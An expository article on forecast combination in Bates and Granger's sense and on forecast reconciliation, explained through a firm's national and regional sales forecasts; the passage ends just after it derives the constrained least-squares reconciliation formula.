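# Bates and Granger's forecast combination and its relation to forecast reconciliation

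## Two problems that are both called combining forecasts

Forecast combination and forecast reconciliation are statistical techniques that produce new forecasts from existing ones. Combination averages several forecasts of one quantity so that their errors partly cancel. Its standard form goes back to a 1969 paper by J. M. Bates and Clive Granger. Reconciliation adjusts forecasts of different quantities that have to add up, such as a national total and its regions, until they do. *Forecast reconciliation* (2024), a review article, lists uses in economics, energy, tourism, retail demand and demography.

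The two techniques have largely developed as separate research areas, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation*. But they share some researchers, and they share so much vocabulary that it is hard to tell which problem a given paper is about.

### One firm, two problems

A firm sells one product in two regions, north and south. For next month, head office forecasts national sales of 100 units. The northern sales team forecasts 46 for its region and the southern team forecasts 60.

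The firm might also pay a consultant, who forecasts national sales of 106. It would then have two forecasts of national sales but need a single figure to plan with. Bates and Granger wrote about this situation in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969, reprinted 2001), where two or more forecasts exist "of the same event". Their data were two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers. They observed that most statisticians and businessmen try to find out which forecast is better, use it and discard the other. They thought this unwise for anyone who mainly wants a good forecast, because the discarded one nearly always holds some useful information of its own. They proposed taking a weighted average instead.

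Without the consultant but with the regions included, the firm has one forecast for each of three quantities: 100 for the nation, 46 for the north and 60 for the south. The regional forecasts sum to 106. National sales are by definition northern sales plus southern sales, so the firm knows before selling anything that the three forecasts cannot all be right, but it does not know which are wrong. The national forecast may be too low, one of the regional forecasts may be too high, or all three may be somewhat off. Meanwhile, the factory plans to make 100 units, while the two warehouses expect to receive 106.

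Such conflicts are common. Past sales add up because they are counts of the same units, but *Forecasting hierarchies*, a chapter in a textbook on demand forecasting, explains that separate forecasts usually do not. According to Li and colleagues, the typical organisational cause is that regional teams produce local forecasts while a central office produces the national one. Even a single department may model each quantity separately, with different data and methods.

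The forecasters may also know different things. Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya (2026), in *Hierarchical forecasting*, give the example of gross domestic product (GDP) and its components. A finance ministry may use its knowledge of the coming year's government payment schedule to forecast public spending, while a central bank may use recent changes in interest rates to forecast investment. Each has good reasons for its forecast, but the component forecasts need not sum to another forecaster's GDP forecast.

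### The terms, with the firm's numbers

A *series* is a quantity observed repeatedly over time. The firm's three series are monthly national, northern and southern sales. A *model* is any source of forecasts, including a statistical procedure, the consultant and the southern sales team. Some papers call this an "expert". A *base forecast* is a model's forecast before anyone combines or adjusts it. Its usual symbol is ŷ, read "y-hat". The firm's base forecasts are 100, 46 and 60.

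The *error* of a forecast is the actual value minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. Suppose the month ends with sales of 48 in the north and 55 in the south, for a national total of 103. The errors are then 3 for head office, 2 for the northern team and −5 for the southern team.

One month provides little evidence about a forecaster, so the remaining terms describe a record of many months. Four invented months are enough to show the arithmetic, but far too few to judge a forecaster. In this example, the northern errors are 2, 2, −2 and −2, and the southern errors are −5, 3, 1 and 1.

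*Bias* is the average error. Both lists sum to zero, so both teams are unbiased on this record. *Mean squared error* is the average of the squared errors, which counts one large miss more heavily than several small ones. It is 4 for the north and 9 for the south. For an unbiased forecast, it equals the *error variance*, which measures how widely the errors scatter around their average. For a biased forecast, it is larger than the error variance. If the southern team had forecast 4 units more in every one of those months, its error variance would still be 9, but its mean squared error would rise by 16, the square of the bias, to 25.

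*Covariance* measures whether two sets of errors move together. For unbiased forecasts, it is the average of the products of the two errors in each month. Here the products are −10, 6, −2 and −2, which average −2. The minus sign means that the southern team tended to forecast too high when the northern team forecast too low. *Correlation* is covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. It equals the covariance divided by the product of the square roots of the two error variances. Those square roots are 2 and 3, so the correlation is −2/(2 × 3) = −1/3.

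The same calculation applies to two models of one series. Head office and the consultant may rely on the same market data and so miss in the same direction month after month, which gives their errors a high positive correlation. Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, uses three numbers to describe the case of two unbiased forecasts: the two error variances and the correlation between the errors. With more forecasts, a convenient way to record all the variances and covariances is in one square table, the *error covariance matrix* W. For the firm's three base forecasts, W has three rows and three columns, with the error variances on the diagonal and the covariances elsewhere.

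The last group of terms concerns adding up. An *accounting constraint* is a linear identity that the actual values always satisfy. The firm has one:

national − north − south = 0

In compact form, this is Cy = 0, where y is the list of the three values and C is the list of multipliers, 1, −1 and −1. Real systems can have hundreds of constraints, and they need not describe a simple tree of totals and parts. For instance, gross domestic product can be measured from income, expenditure or output, and the three results must agree.

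A set of forecasts is *coherent* if it satisfies the constraints exactly. Its *incoherence* is the amount by which it misses them, here 100 − 46 − 60 = −6. Coherence is a property of the set, so the forecast of 46 can't be coherent or incoherent by itself. Coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate. The forecasts 100, 30 and 70 are coherent, but with actual sales of 103, 48 and 55, they would have been much less accurate for both regions than the teams' forecasts.

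All of this applies to point forecasts, meaning single numbers that stand for the expected value. The expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values, but other summaries don't generally add up this way. For example, a firm might ask for the 95th percentile of sales, the level that sales should exceed only one time in twenty. Two regions seldom have an exceptional month together, so their 95th percentiles usually sum to more than the national one, even when all the forecasts are correct. *Coherence is not enough* (2026) measures such discrepancies in Australian tourism data. In the median case, two natural ways to construct the national 95th percentile differed by 159.9% of the width of the 90% prediction interval, the range that should contain the outcome nine times in ten.

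### The two problems side by side

Girolimetto and Di Fonzo (2024), in *Coherent forecast combination for linearly constrained multiple time series*, distinguish the two literatures in much the same way as we distinguished the firm's two problems. Classical combination handles one series at a time, without using the constraints that link it to other series. Classical reconciliation starts with a single base forecast for each series and adjusts the forecasts to satisfy the constraints.

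| | Forecast combination | Forecast reconciliation |
|---|---|---|
| What is being forecast | One series: national sales | Several linked series: national, northern and southern sales |
| Base forecasts per series | Two or more: 100 and 106 | One: 100 for the nation, 46 for the north, 60 for the south |
| Source of the second opinion | Another model of the same series | The forecasts of the other series, by way of the constraint |
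| What comes out | One figure for national sales | A revised figure for each of the three series |
| Must the output add up? | No | Yes, exactly |

The last row matters when the firm has two models for each region as well as for the nation, and averages each pair separately. The three averaged forecasts may well be better, but the regional ones will generally still not add up to the national one. The firm then has both problems, which Girolimetto and Di Fonzo consider common in practice, since organisations tend to run statistical methods, machine learning and human judgement in parallel.

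### Why the names mislead

*Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series* (Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2011) has "combination" in its title but addresses the second problem, reconciliation. Hierarchical series are arranged in levels, like a nation and its regions. The method starts from one base forecast for every series at every level and returns a coherent set. It does not use a second model of the same series.

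In the working-paper version, Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues (2010) describe using a regression "to optimally combine and reconcile" the forecasts, and their keywords include both "combining forecasts" and "reconciling forecasts". They had a reason to say "combine", since each revised forecast is a *linear combination* of the base forecasts in the algebraic sense. The method multiplies each base forecast by some number and adds up the results. The multipliers may be negative, as the southern forecast's multiplier is in the revised forecast for the north.

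That is quite different from averaging two forecasts of the same quantity. The average of the northern and southern forecasts is 53, which is not a sensible forecast of sales in either region. Someone who knows combination only from Bates and Granger could easily assume from the 2011 paper's title that it offers a way of choosing among rival models, which it does not.

The vocabulary shifted unevenly over the following years. In *Optimally Reconciling Forecasts in a Hierarchy*, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos (2014) recommended weighted averages of forecasts from different levels and called the approach "optimal reconciliation". In a conference talk the same year, *Forecasting hierarchical (and grouped) time series*, Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues still called it the "optimal combination" approach.

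Two versions of one later paper show the change most clearly. The working paper, Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2015), *Forecasting hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization*, refers to the "combination forecasts" of 2011 and calls the adding-up requirement "aggregate consistency". The journal version, Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019), *Optimal forecast reconciliation for hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization*, calls the same 2011 method a "reconciliation algorithm" and the same requirement "coherence". The later terms are now the usual ones.

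Some software still uses the old name. The manual for the R package hts (*Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series*, by Hyndman, Lee and colleagues) uses the phrase "optimal combination reconciliation". The function `combinef` performs the reconciliation, and the user selects the method with the option `comb`. The input to `combinef` is a table with one column for each series in the hierarchy. The firm could enter 100, 46 and 60, but there is no column for the consultant's 106.

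A reader can't tell which problem a paper addresses from the author's name either. Hyndman also co-wrote *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a long survey of more than fifty years of work on combination in the older sense, where several forecasts of a single target series are combined.

### Whether the old name was right after all

The wording of the 2011 title seems justified, because the firm has two forecasts of national sales in both problems. In the first problem, head office forecasts 100 and the consultant forecasts 106. In the second, head office again forecasts 100, and the regional forecasts add up to 106. Head office's figure is the *direct forecast*, the base forecast for the series in question. The regional total is an *indirect forecast*, which the firm deduces from forecasts of other series through the constraint. The regions have indirect forecasts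 too. If the nation will sell 100 and the south 60, then the north must sell 40, but the northern team's own forecast is 46.

Reconciliation resembles Bates and Granger's average if the indirect forecast implied by the constraint is treated as a second forecast of the same quantity. Hollyman, Petropoulos and Tipping (2021), in *Understanding forecast reconciliation*, reformulated reconciliation as a combination to find out why reconciled forecasts tend to be more accurate. Li and colleagues proved that the two are equivalent for a wide class of reconciliation methods.

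Some caution is still needed. The indirect forecast of 106 depends on the two regional forecasts, which the firm must revise at the same time, whereas the consultant's 106 depends on neither. The firm would also need its three separate averages, one for each series, to be coherent, which ordinary averaging does not guarantee. Nguyen and colleagues also question where the improvement comes from. In most published tests, each base forecast uses only the history of its own series, so reconciliation both enforces a true constraint and pools information from across the series, and either could account for a gain in accuracy.

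The two questions are whether reconciliation is a case of combination in Bates and Granger's sense, and how each method affects the accuracy and coherence of a firm's forecasts of 100, 46 and 60.

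## Bates and Granger's argument for averaging two forecasts

*The Combination of Forecasts* gives two reasons why the less accurate of two forecasts may still be useful. Suppose the consultant has been less accurate than head office. The consultant may have used information that head office did not consider, such as a competitor's plan to close a factory. Or both may have used the same information but assumed different relationships between the variables. For example, one may expect sales to grow by a fixed number of units each year and the other by a fixed percentage.

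Bates and Granger wrote that combining two forecasts based on different assumptions sometimes, but not necessarily, produces a forecast better than the better of the two. Granger later made the point more precise in a remark that Wallis quotes in *Combining Forecasts* (2011). If two forecasts use the same information, a combination can beat both only if both were suboptimal. If they use different information, the combination can be better even when each forecast is the best possible from what its author knew.

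Some statisticians took this as an argument against combining. When Paul Newbold and Granger published a large comparison of forecasting methods in 1974, several discussants objected that if averaging improves a fitted model's forecasts, the model was wrong. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, traces the objection to a tradition in which the statistician's job was to identify the process behind the data. The discussants are right when the forecasts use the same information, but the firm can still average two forecasts this month even if nobody can find the fault in either model. The objection does not apply when a consultant knows something that head office doesn't.

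### The best weight for two forecasts

In their mathematical argument, Bates and Granger assume that both forecasts are unbiased forecasts of the same series and that the two weights sum to one. They also assume that the forecasts' error variances and the correlation between their errors are known and constant.

Let σ₁² be head office's error variance, σ₂² the consultant's, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The firm gives head office the weight w₁ and the consultant the weight w₂ = 1 − w₁:

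combined forecast = w₁ŷ₁ + w₂ŷ₂

Because the weights sum to one, the error of the combined forecast is the same weighted average of the two errors, w₁e₁ + w₂e₂. Both errors average zero, so the combined error does too, whatever the weights. Squaring it and taking the average gives its variance:

combined variance = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂ρσ₁σ₂

Plotted against w₁, this is a U-shaped curve. The lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* confirm that it has a lowest point by showing that its second derivative is twice the variance of e₁ − e₂, which is positive unless the two errors always move in step. At the lowest point the slope is zero, which gives the best weight for head office:

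w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Putting this weight back into the variance gives the minimum:

minimum variance = σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The minimum can't exceed the smaller of the two error variances. The firm is free to give the better forecast a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0, so the best choice of weights must do at least as well as that. Algebra also shows the size of the gain. If head office is the more accurate, combining reduces its error variance by

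σ₁²(σ₁ − ρσ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The numerator contains a square, so the gain is never negative. It is zero only when ρ = σ₁/σ₂. This happens, for instance, if the consultant copies head office's forecast and adds random noise to it. The consultant's error is then head office's error plus unrelated noise, so averaging the two forecasts cannot improve on head office's forecast. In the usual terms, which Clements gives, head office's forecast is then "conditionally efficient" with respect to the consultant's, or "encompasses" it.

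Suppose that head office's forecast has an error variance of 4 and the consultant's has 9. The standard deviations are then 2 and 3, so with a correlation of 0.2, the covariance is 0.2 × 2 × 3 = 1.2. Head office's weight is (9 − 1.2)/(4 + 9 − 2.4) = 7.8/10.6, or 0.74, and the minimum variance is 36 × 0.96/10.6 = 3.26. The combined forecast for next month is 101.6. Equal weights would give a variance of 3.85, still slightly lower than head office's 4.

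The table repeats the calculation for other correlations, with the same two error variances.

| Correlation ρ | Weight on head office | Weight on consultant | Combined variance | Variance with equal weights | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 2.77 | 3.25 | 101.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 3.26 | 3.85 | 101.6 |
| 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 | 5.25 | 100.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | −0.24 | 3.81 | 5.65 | 98.6 |
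| 0.95 | 2.06 | −1.06 | 2.19 | 6.10 | 93.6 |

The guarantee covers only the best weights. Equal weights do worse than head office alone as soon as the correlation exceeds 0.25.

Equal weights are optimal when the two forecasts are equally accurate, whatever the correlation between their errors. The correlation still determines how much averaging reduces the error variance. Clements gives the combined variance in this case as σ²(1 + ρ)/2, which is half the original variance if the errors are uncorrelated and no improvement if they are perfectly correlated.

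### Negative weights

With a correlation of 0.8, the best weights are 1.24 and −0.24, and the combined forecast is 98.6, which is lower than both original forecasts. This is correct, although it looks like a mistake, because the difference between the two forecasts is evidence about the errors in both.

The consultant's forecast is 6 units higher than head office's. If their errors are only weakly correlated, the consultant's forecast is mainly separate evidence that sales will exceed 100, and the firm should raise its forecast above that figure. With a correlation of 0.8, they usually miss in the same direction, and the consultant usually misses by more. When the consultant's forecast is well above head office's, both are then probably too high, the consultant's by more. The best estimate of head office's error (sales minus forecast) is w₂ times the gap of 6 units, which is +1.6 units when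 the correlation is 0.2 and −1.4 units when it is 0.8.

The weight on the less accurate forecast turns negative when ρ is greater than σ₁/σ₂, here 2/3. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) derives the same condition for two measurements of one quantity. The combined variance is highest at this correlation and falls on either side of it, so a forecast with a negative weight still reduces the combined variance. In the firm's case, the consultant's forecast adds nothing at a correlation of 2/3, but at 0.8 it is useful again because it helps estimate head office's error.

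This use of the second forecast depends heavily on the correlation being right. As the correlation in the table rises from 0.8 to 0.95, head office's weight rises from 1.24 to 2.06 and the apparent variance falls from 3.81 to 2.19. A small error in the correlation could therefore make the firm far too confident. The 2016 paper specifically warns of this and adds that assuming a correlation of 1 is not always the cautious choice.

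Many forecasters forbid negative weights. At a correlation of 0.8, that would leave the firm with head office's forecast alone. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) shows that this ban is equivalent to computing unrestricted weights from an error covariance matrix with some entries reduced. For the firm, that would mean reducing the covariance from 4.8 to 4 and the consultant's error variance from 9 to 7.4. The ban is sensible if the firm suspects that its record overstates the correlation. If the record is accurate, the ban prevents the firm from lowering its error variance from 4 to 3.81.

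### The airline forecasts

The 1969 paper grew out of an example George Barnard published in 1963, which compared two methods of forecasting world airline passenger miles one month ahead. One was Robert Brown's version of exponential smoothing, which forecasts from an average of past values that gives older values less weight. The other was the method of George Box and Gwilym Jenkins, which fits a model relating each value to earlier values and earlier errors. Barnard found that a simple average of the two forecasts was more accurate than either. Granger (2001) recalled that the obvious next question was whether a weighted average would be better still.

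In *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, Liu and Vasnev (2026) reproduce the errors that Bates and Granger printed for the twelve months of 1953. The mean squared error was 196 for exponential smoothing, 188 for Box-Jenkins and 150 for the equal-weight average of the two, which is 20% lower than for Box-Jenkins. Much of the gain came from a few months in which the methods erred in opposite directions. In July, exponential smoothing was 24 too high and Box-Jenkins 10 too low, so the average was only 7 too high. In March, both were too low, by 18 and 24, so averaging could not help much.

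The formula accounts for these figures well. The two methods were almost equally accurate, with an average mean squared error of 192, and their monthly errors had a correlation of about 0.56 when biases are ignored. Clements's expression for equally accurate forecasts gives the combined forecast a mean squared error of 192 × 1.56/2 = 150. The best fixed weights for 1953, chosen with hindsight, are 0.47 and 0.53, which also give 150. The 1953 results are therefore good evidence for averaging but not for the extra effort of using unequal weights.

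A forecaster does not have hindsight, so Bates and Granger proposed computing each month's weights from errors already observed. Wang and colleagues count five such procedures. Some use only recent months, while others use the whole record but discount older errors so that the weights follow changes in the forecasters' relative accuracy. When there is no record yet, each forecast starts with a weight of 0.5, according to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026).

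The simplest procedure ignores the correlation and weights the two methods in inverse proportion to their sums of squared errors over the window. In January 1953 the errors were 1 for exponential smoothing and −3 for Box-Jenkins. If the record began there, exponential smoothing would receive a weight of 9/(1 + 9) = 0.9 for February. This weight would fall to 0.64 for July and 0.50 for September. The weights would change a lot at first, when they were based on very few errors, and this would not improve the forecasts, whose mean squared error over the whole year would again be 150.

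Many later papers use "Bates-Granger weights" to mean this simple version. *High-dimensional point forecast combinations for emergency department demand* (2025) uses it to combine sixteen forecasting models of hospital demand, again without the correlations. The simple weights differ considerably from the optimal weight derived above and are never negative.

### More than two forecasts

The 1969 paper covered only pairs of forecasts. According to Wang and colleagues, Newbold and Granger extended the method to any number of forecasts in 1974. In *Some Comments on the Combination of Forecasts* (1975), Dickinson derived the exact weights, proved that the combination's error variance is no greater than that of any component forecast, and explained why negative weights occur.

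The reasoning is the same as for two forecasts. Suppose the firm moves a little weight from one forecast to another, keeping the sum at one. If the combined error has a higher covariance with the first forecast's error than with the second's, the move reduces the combined variance. At the best weights no such move can help, so the combined error must have the same covariance with every individual error. In matrix form, Ww = c1, where w is the list of weights, 1 is a column of ones and c is that common covariance. Solving for the weights and making them sum to one gives

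w = W⁻¹1 / (1′W⁻¹1)

Here W⁻¹ is the inverse of the error covariance matrix. The numerator contains the row sums of W⁻¹ and the denominator is the sum of all its entries, so each forecast's weight is its row's share of the total. The minimum variance is 1/(1′W⁻¹1). For head office and the consultant with a correlation of 0.2, the row sums are 7.8/34.56 and 2.8/34.56, which give the weights 0.74 and 0.26 again.

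Adding forecasts runs into a limit when their errors have something in common. Take m forecasts with the same error variance σ² and the same positive correlation ρ between every pair. No forecast differs from any other, so the best weights are all 1/m. The combined variance then contains m variance terms of σ²/m² and m(m − 1) covariance terms of ρσ²/m². They add up to

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/m

The last term shrinks towards zero as m grows, but ρσ² stays. With an error variance of 4 for each forecast, the combined variances are:

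| Number of forecasts | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 2.40 | 3.00 | 3.60 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 2.50 | 3.40 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 2.20 | 3.28 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 2.02 | 3.21 |
| No limit | 0.80 | 2.00 | 3.20 |

With a correlation of 0.5, averaging two forecasts achieves half of the possible improvement, and averaging ten achieves 90%. If the correlation is 0.8, averaging forecasts from a hundred consultants still leaves the error variance above 3.2.

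Each forecast's error can be split into a common part, with variance ρσ², and an individual part. Averaging cancels only the individual parts, so ρσ² is the floor for the variance of the average's error. Wallis describes forecasters who share public information and each have some private information. The noise in the public information enters every forecast, so it remains in the average however many forecasters there are. Pooling the private information, instead of the forecasts based on it, could bring the error variance below the floor.

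According to Clemen, Newbold and Granger found that weights relying on estimated correlations performed poorly in their tests, and they recommended ignoring correlations when computing weights.

### The regression version

In *Improved methods of combining forecasts*, published in 1984, Granger and Ramu Ramanathan treated the choice of weights as a regression. The firm takes its past months and finds the multipliers that would have brought the two forecasts closest to actual sales, as measured by the sum of squared errors. *Time-varying Forecast Combination for High-Dimensional Data* (2020) writes out their three versions, in essence as follows:

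1. sales = w₁ŷ₁ + w₂ŷ₂ + error, with w₁ + w₂ = 1
2. sales = w₁ŷ₁ + w₂ŷ₂ + error, with no restriction on the weights
3. sales = a + w₁ŷ₁ + w₂ŷ₂ + error, with a constant a and no restriction on the weights

The restricted version is Bates and Granger's method in another form. Clements shows that it amounts to regressing head office's past errors on the differences between those errors and the consultant's, with the slope as the consultant's weight. The negative weights came from this same calculation, which used the gap between the forecasts to predict head office's error.

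The version with a constant drops two of the original premises, that the forecasts are unbiased and that the weights sum to one. The constant absorbs any bias, and freeing the weights can help even when there is none. Suppose that monthly sales vary around an average of 100 with a variance of 16, and that a forecaster reports each month's true figure plus unrelated noise with a variance of 4. The forecasts are unbiased, but they vary too much. When the forecast is 110, sales are more likely to be about 108. The rule 20 + 0.8 × forecast corrects this and lowers the error variance from 4 to 3.2. This correction would be impossible if the weights had to sum to one, because a single forecast would then have a weight of 1.

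In the same example, if average sales rise to 150 and the forecaster's average forecast rises to match, the rule gives an average forecast of 20 + 0.8 × 150 = 140, which is 10 too low. If the weights sum to one, the combination is unbiased whenever both forecasts are unbiased at the new level. The sum-to-one rule therefore gives up some accuracy in stable conditions to protect against bias when the level of the series changes.

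Granger and Ramanathan tested the methods on forecasts of quarterly hog prices and concluded that the version with a constant was best, both within the sample used to estimate the weights and outside it. The result within the sample was inevitable, since the other two versions are special cases of this one and can't fit the same data more closely. The result outside the sample supports including a constant, but it comes from only one commodity. Clemen notes that later authors contested the recommendation with theory, data and simulations, and that others had proposed combining forecasts by regression as early as 1967.

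### Dropping the premises

The bias of a combined forecast is the weighted average of the individual biases. If head office and the consultant are both 3 units too low on average, every combination with weights that sum to one is also 3 units too low. If one is 3 too low and the other 3 too high, equal weights remove the bias. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* lists checking for and correcting bias as the first step of Bates and Granger's procedure. The correction can be an average amount or an average percentage.

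In the appendix of their 1969 paper, Bates and Granger forecast an output index for gas, electricity and water from 1950 to 1965 with two trends, one growing by a constant amount and the other by a constant percentage. Clements reports a later recalculation in which the constant-percentage trend had a sum of squared errors of 84.4, against 263.3 for the constant-amount trend. Even so, giving the less accurate forecast a weight of 0.16 in the average reduced the sum to 78.8.

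However, the two trends had opposite biases, with the constant-amount trend on average 2.1 points too low and the constant-percentage trend 1.1 points too high. When each year's forecast was adjusted by the average of its own past errors, the sum for the constant-percentage trend alone was 77.0, and no average with two positive weights could improve on it. The best weight on the other trend was now −0.22, which brought the sum down to 72.6. These weights were calculated from the whole record, so nobody could have known them in advance. But much of the apparent gain from combining came from correcting bias, which the forecaster could have done with one forecast.

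Bias also affects the airline figures. Bates and Granger called the 1953 results variances, but Liu and Vasnev relabel them as mean squared errors. The exponential smoothing forecasts were too high by an average of 4.75 that year, and the Box-Jenkins forecasts by 2.17. Subtracting the squared biases leaves error variances of about 174 for exponential smoothing and 183 for Box-Jenkins, so exponential smoothing becomes the more accurate method. The equal-weight average still has a lower error variance than either, at 138.

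**Known variances and correlation.** Suppose the firm believes the correlation is 0.8 and uses the weights 1.24 and −0.24, but the true correlation is 0.2. Its combined variance is then 5.90, far worse than the 4 from head office alone. The opposite mistake does less harm: using 0.74 and 0.26 when the correlation is really 0.8 gives 4.66, which is still worse than head office alone. Combining is therefore guaranteed not to hurt only when the weights are computed from the true variances and correlation, which in practice a firm has to estimate.

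Assuming a correlation of zero is a reasonable compromise when the true correlation is low. The weights are then 9/13 and 4/13, which give a variance of 3.28 if the true correlation is 0.2, almost the minimum, but 4.81 if it is 0.8.

If one forecaster improves or the market changes, last year's best weights may be poor ones this year. Bates and Granger's moving windows and discounting were meant for this situation, but they rely on fewer observations. Sudden changes in the data make the optimal weights harder to know, but they can also make some average of the forecasts more valuable. Wang and colleagues list such changes as a common reason to combine forecasts, because models that adapt at different speeds will not all fail together.

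Bates and Granger choose weights that minimise the error variance. This measures loss by squared error, so a forecast 5 units too high counts as much as one 5 units too low. For a firm that loses customers when it runs out of stock, forecasting too low may be worse. Clements discusses a result showing that, for error distributions with a certain kind of symmetry, including the normal distribution, almost any measure of loss leads to the same weights and changes only the constant added to the combined forecast. The firm could then keep Bates and Granger's weights and add a few units to the forecast as a safety margin.

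The four premises do not require errors to be unrelated from month to month, and the optimal weights remain the best fixed weights when errors persist. But Bates and Granger's formula then leaves information unused. Liu and Vasnev found that the errors of the combined airline forecasts had a correlation of around 0.54 from one month to the next, so a forecast that was too high tended to be followed by another that was too high. They added half of the previous month's error to each combined forecast, and the mean squared error for 1953 fell from 150 to 103. This 31% improvement was larger than the 20% gained by combining the forecasts. They chose the factor of one half for simplicity after seeing the data, so a forecaster in 1953 could not have counted on the full gain.

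Bates and Granger's method requires all the forecasts to be of the same series, because weights that sum to one preserve unbiasedness only if every forecast targets the same value. An indirect forecast, such as a sum of regional forecasts, meets this requirement. The lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* describe a company that combines its econometrics group's sales forecast with the sum of its regional sales managers' forecasts. If a firm forecast national sales of 100 directly, while its northern and southern teams expected 46 and 60, equal weights would give a national forecast of 103. The firm would plan for that figure, but its teams' forecasts would still add up to 106.

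## Adjusting forecasts of different series until they add up

To get plans that agree, the firm has to change the national forecast, the regional forecasts or both. Economists faced the same problem with national accounts decades before forecasters worked on it.

### Balancing the national accounts

A country's GDP should be the same whether it is measured from spending or from income, because every purchase is income for somebody. But the two totals come from different surveys and tax records and seldom match. Chen (2010) explains in *Reconciling the System of U.S. Accounts* that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes the gap as a "statistical discrepancy".

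Stone, Champernowne and Meade (1942), in *The Precision of National Income Estimates*, proposed closing such gaps by adjusting all the estimates at once and moving the least reliable ones most. For example, if the income-based and spending-based totals are 10 apart and have independent errors with variances of 9 and 1, the income-based total moves by 9 and the spending-based total by 1.

In 1978 the econometrician R. P. Byron restated the method as constrained least squares. The statistician picks the set of figures that satisfies the accounting constraints while changing the original estimates as little as possible, and a change to a reliable estimate counts for more than the same change to an unreliable one. Byron also gave an algorithm that made the calculation practical for large systems. Chen later used the method on the 2002 US accounts, with 134 constraints and more than 9,000 variables.

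National statistical offices were nevertheless slow to adopt the method. According to Chen, the first obstacle was limited computer memory, and the second was too little objective information about how reliable each estimate was. Some of the US survey figures came with published sampling errors, but the corrections staff had made to those figures did not. Experienced analysts therefore graded the corrections on a five-point scale, and Chen converted each grade into a margin of error. Stone and colleagues had already suggested setting such margins by expert judgement.

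No one can check these judgements afterwards, because the true value of last year's national income never becomes known. Nguyen and colleagues point out that forecasts, by contrast, can be compared with the outcome. At the end of the month the firm learns what it sold, usually without measurement error. After a few years it has a record of how large each forecast's errors tend to be and whether the errors are correlated. It can also check whether adjusting the forecasts made them more accurate.

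### Two ways to write the constraint

The firm's constraint is Cy = 0, with C as the row of multipliers (1, −1, −1).

Much of the forecasting literature writes the same constraint as y = Sb. Here b contains only the most detailed series, northern and southern sales, and the *summing matrix* S contains the instructions for building all three series from them:

| | × north | × south |
|---|---|---|
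| National sales | 1 | 1 |
| Northern sales | 1 | 0 |
| Southern sales | 0 | 1 |

The equation Cy = 0 tests whether three numbers are coherent, and y = Sb computes three coherent numbers from any two regional ones. Both describe the same coherent sets, so the choice between them is a matter of convenience.

The form based on C can be considerably more convenient. Hyndman and colleagues illustrate their notation with a total that splits into three parts, each of which splits into three, and each of those into three again. This makes 40 series, of which 27 are at the bottom and 13 are sums. *Point and probabilistic forecast reconciliation for general linearly constrained multiple time series* (2023) compares the reconciliation formulas that follow from the two forms. For a hierarchy of this size, the formula based on S requires inverting a 40 × 40 matrix and a 27 × 27 matrix, while the one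 based on C requires inverting only a 13 × 13 matrix.

### Bottom-up and top-down

Before reconciliation, forecasters usually kept the forecasts at one level and derived the rest from them. *Bottom-up* forecasting keeps the most detailed forecasts and adds them up. The firm would keep 46 and 60 and replace head office's 100 with 106.

*Top-down* forecasting keeps the forecast of the total and divides it according to past shares. If the north has accounted for 45% of sales, the firm would keep the total of 100 and plan for 45 in the north and 55 in the south. Companies that forecast at several levels often use *middle-out* forecasting, which starts with forecasts at an intermediate level, adds them up to get the levels above and divides them to get the levels below.

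Researchers argued for decades about which practice was better. Hyndman and colleagues trace the debate to 1960, when Grunfeld and Griliches argued that detailed data contain so many errors that forecasting the total directly may be more accurate. Orcutt and co-authors replied in 1968 that adding up the data first throws away a lot of information. Most of the empirical comparisons that Hyndman and colleagues list favoured bottom-up forecasting. Theoretical work found that neither practice is better in general, because the result depends on how the component series vary together.

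Bottom-up and top-down forecasting both discard forecasts that may contain useful information. Bottom-up uses none of what head office knows about the national market, and top-down uses none of what the regional teams know. Bates and Granger had made the same criticism of people who choose between two forecasts of one series.

Top-down forecasts can also be biased. Suppose the northern team knows about a new distributor, and expected sales are now 50 in each region. Head office correctly forecasts total sales of 100, but the old shares still give 45 and 55. Hyndman and colleagues prove that no fixed set of shares can guarantee unbiased regional forecasts, even when every base forecast is unbiased. Bottom-up avoids this problem because the sum of unbiased forecasts is unbiased.

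### Deriving the adjustment

Byron's approach uses all three forecasts. Let ŷ be the list of base forecasts, ỹ the list of reconciled forecasts and W the error covariance matrix. The firm chooses ỹ to minimise

(ỹ − ŷ)′W⁻¹(ỹ − ŷ), subject to Cỹ = 0

If the errors are independent, this expression is the sum of the squared adjustments, each divided by its forecast's error variance. Adjusting an accurate forecast by one unit therefore adds more to the sum than adjusting an inaccurate one by the same amount.

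The standard technique for such problems, the method of Lagrange multipliers, introduces one extra unknown for each constraint. With λ as the list of these unknowns, the condition for a minimum is

W⁻¹(ỹ − ŷ) + C′λ = 0, and so ỹ = ŷ − WC′λ

To find λ, multiply both sides by C. The left side becomes zero, because the reconciled forecasts are coherent, which leaves

0 = Cŷ − CWC′λ, and so λ = (CWC′)⁻¹Cŷ

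Putting this back into the expression for ỹ gives the reconciliation formula:

ỹ = ŷ − WC′(CWC′)⁻¹Cŷ

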